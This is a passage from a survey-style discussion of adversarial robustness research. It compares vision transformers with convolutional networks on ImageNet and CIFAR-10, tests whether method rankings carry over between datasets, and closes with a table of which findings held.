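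### Vision transformers on ImageNet

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them with attention layers, which let each patch use information from every other patch. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, whose filters detect the same local patterns everywhere in the image. In ordinary training, researchers compensate with strong data augmentation.

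This recipe works badly for adversarial training. With it, Debenedetti and colleagues got 28.70% robust accuracy from an XCiT-S12, whereas a ResNet-50 of about the same size reached 35.51% in earlier work. It would have been easy to conclude that transformers are less robust. Changing three settings reversed the order:

| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
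| Raising ε gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Also using only light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Also using ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation here means random crops, flips and small colour changes. The strong version adds mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and blanked-out random rectangles. Removing these additions raised robust accuracy by 9.4 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. In ordinary training, however, the light version lowered the same network's clean accuracy from 80.53% to 78.96%.

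On CIFAR-10, by contrast, CutMix improved the robust accuracy of large WideResNets when combined with weight averaging. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a network already needs much of its capacity for attacked images and has little left for heavily altered ones. This explanation fits CutMix's poor results on some small CIFAR-10 networks. However, the recipe doesn't list weight averaging, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that CutMix would fail when combined with it.

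The preference for high weight decay carried over from CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues had found that larger values improved robust accuracy. The best value was 0.5, although PoolFormer, a related architecture, failed to train with it. This value isn't comparable with Pang and colleagues' 0.0005 because the optimisers differ.

The light recipe also helped a modern convolutional network, raising ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 0.08% with its original recipe to 44.44%. That is 2.7 points above the XCiT-S12, which has slightly fewer parameters. At about 104 million parameters, Peng and colleagues' redesigned WideResNet scored 48.94% and the XCiT-L12 scored 47.60%. These results don't support a general advantage for transformers on ImageNet. Much of the apparent difference between architectures came from how well their training was tuned.

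Debenedetti and colleagues successfully used a small testbed to choose their augmentation. They trained an XCiT with 3 million parameters on 100 classes, once for each of the 16 combinations of four augmentations. The lightest settings did best, by 3.8 points there and by more on the full dataset. Unlike CIFAR-10, this testbed kept the large images, the usual budget and the type of network, and changed only the number of classes and the network's size. They still adjusted one setting, using ten epochs of gradually rising ε on the full dataset instead of the twenty that worked best with 100 classes, because each epoch on the full dataset contains ten times as many images.

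### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

WideResNets held the top places for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench for years while transformers led for ImageNet. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that transformers had lacked training images, and they trained standard ones on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and 50 million generated images. An epoch here means 50,000 images:

| Network | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
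| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last result is higher than the 73.71% of the best WideResNet, although RobustBench had not listed it by April 2026. The paper describes it as a 3.9-point improvement on the previous best. Most of that comes from longer training. After 2,000 epochs, the ViT-L/2 leads the WideResNet-70-16, which has roughly as many parameters, by 1.5 points. Another 8,000 epochs add 2.8 points, but the WideResNet-70-16 was not trained for those extra epochs in this comparison. The smaller ViT-B/2 is better evidence for the architecture, since it slightly beats the WideResNet in the same number of epochs with a third of the parameters.

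The best settings mostly differed only slightly between the two architectures. The transformer did best with a TRADES β of 3, whereas earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. At β = 5 the transformer lost only 0.33 points, a difference that another seed might reverse. The choice of optimiser affected the transformer far more. With stochastic gradient descent, which is usual for WideResNets, the ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, compared with 94.35% with the Lion optimiser. A WideResNet-28-10 scored almost the same with either optimiser, at 67.31% and 67.42% robust accuracy. An experimenter who kept the WideResNet settings would therefore have rejected the transformer because of the optimiser.

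### Do rankings carry over?

The direct way to test the second sense of transfer is to rank the same methods on two datasets and compare the orders. Kendall's rank correlation does this by looking at every pair of methods:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

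*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) applies this measure to all the distinct networks in a large catalogue of small architectures. It compares clean with robust accuracy within CIFAR-100 and within a version of ImageNet reduced to 16×16 pixels and 120 classes. High values would mean that networks with high clean accuracy also tend to be robust. They would not show whether the networks that are robust on one dataset are also robust on another.

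Peng and colleagues' results allow a small test between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained four networks with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART on both datasets and attacked them with AutoAttack. Each cell gives the three accuracies in that order:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.97, 49.91, 47.17 | 23.78, 25.05, 25.35 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-50, redesigned | 50.94, 51.23, 49.19 | 24.99, 25.83, 26.97 | −0.33 |
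| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.45, 51.79, 50.30 | 23.64, 25.47, 25.78 | 0.33 |
| WideResNet-28-10, redesigned | 51.96, 52.10, 50.81 | 25.14, 25.68, 26.11 | −0.33 |

MART trails TRADES on all four networks on CIFAR-10 and leads it on all four on CIFAR-100. Some of the other pairs are practically ties. The τ of −1 for the ResNet-50 depends on a CIFAR-10 gap of 0.06 points, or six images. With only three methods, each τ can take four values and is weak evidence on its own. The consistent reversal of MART and TRADES is stronger evidence, and it occurred between two datasets with the same image size, number of training images and budget.

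Four activation functions ranked differently on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues' order was SiLU (42.3%), ELU (about 41%), their smooth version of ReLU (40.3%) and ReLU (33.0%). On CIFAR-10, the smooth ReLU came first and ReLU second, with SiLU and ELU below them. If SiLU's lower training error means that it beat ELU, two of the six pairs have the same order on both datasets and four have opposite orders, so τ is −0.33. The results for larger CIFAR-10 networks show that better settings would probably have given a different order.

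These comparisons are too few to estimate how well rankings transfer, but they show that a change of dataset can reverse a ranking, especially when the methods differ by a point or two and nobody has tuned them separately for each dataset. Large, consistent effects are safer to generalize. For example, the redesigned networks beat the originals on all three datasets.

Leaderboards can't easily show whether a CIFAR-10 finding holds on ImageNet, because the entries for the two datasets differ in architecture, training data and recipe as well as method. They also compare models at a single perturbation budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) criticises existing benchmarks for this, because it doesn't show how a model behaves over a range of budgets.

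Methods that modify an existing robust network are the easiest to test on ImageNet because they avoid most of the training. Wang replaces the final classification layer with one based on distances to class averages and fine-tunes only the classifier. He reports improvements for existing robust models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One step of his method disrupts gradients, so he also attacks substitute models, including the original network. The result depends on how good those substitutes are. The paper is an unreviewed preprint and addresses the first sense of transfer.

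### Language models

In 2024 the research organisation FAR AI reported that increasing the size of language models did little by itself for robustness, while adversarially trained models improved more clearly with scale. A later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), covers adversarially trained text classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Each round of training added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, then used 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean texts. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image classifiers.

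Attacks on text only loosely resemble attacks on images. An attacker can raise a pixel's colour value by 2 levels, but text attacks have to replace or add whole tokens (words or word fragments). A gradient therefore only suggests which replacements might work, and text has no counterpart to the small ℓ∞ budget that would keep the meaning unchanged. This makes the search harder, which can widen the gap between accuracy under attack and true robustness. Despite the shared trend with model size, no particular setting or ranking from CIFAR-10 should be expected to carry over to text.

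### Findings that held, failed or remain untested

The last column refers only to the experiments discussed above.

| Finding on CIFAR-10 | Evidence elsewhere | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training resists multi-step attacks | ImageNet convolutional networks and transformers | Held |
| Robustness costs clean accuracy | ImageNet, with losses from 2 to 9 points | Held for images |
| Larger networks are more robust | ImageNet, up to 638 layers | Held |
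| Single-step training gives weaker networks | ImageNet ResNet-50 and XCiT-L12 | Held |
| Adversarial training benefits from high weight decay | XCiT on ImageNet; PoolFormer failed to train | Mostly held |
| Smooth activation functions help in some settings | Larger and more consistent gains on ImageNet | Held, with a different size and order |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduce robustness | They helped on ImageNet | Failed |
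| CutMix helps large networks | A mixture of strong augmentations hurt transformers on ImageNet | Failed as a general rule |
| WideResNets are more robust than transformers | Depends on the recipe on ImageNet; reversed on CIFAR-10 with generated images | Failed |
| TRADES beats MART | MART led on CIFAR-100 | Failed there; untested on ImageNet |
| Robust accuracy falls late in training | One longer ImageNet run lost 1.8 points | Unclear |
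| Wider networks need a larger β | – | Untested on ImageNet |
| Generated images and robust distillation help | Generated images helped transformers on CIFAR-10 | Untested on ImageNet |
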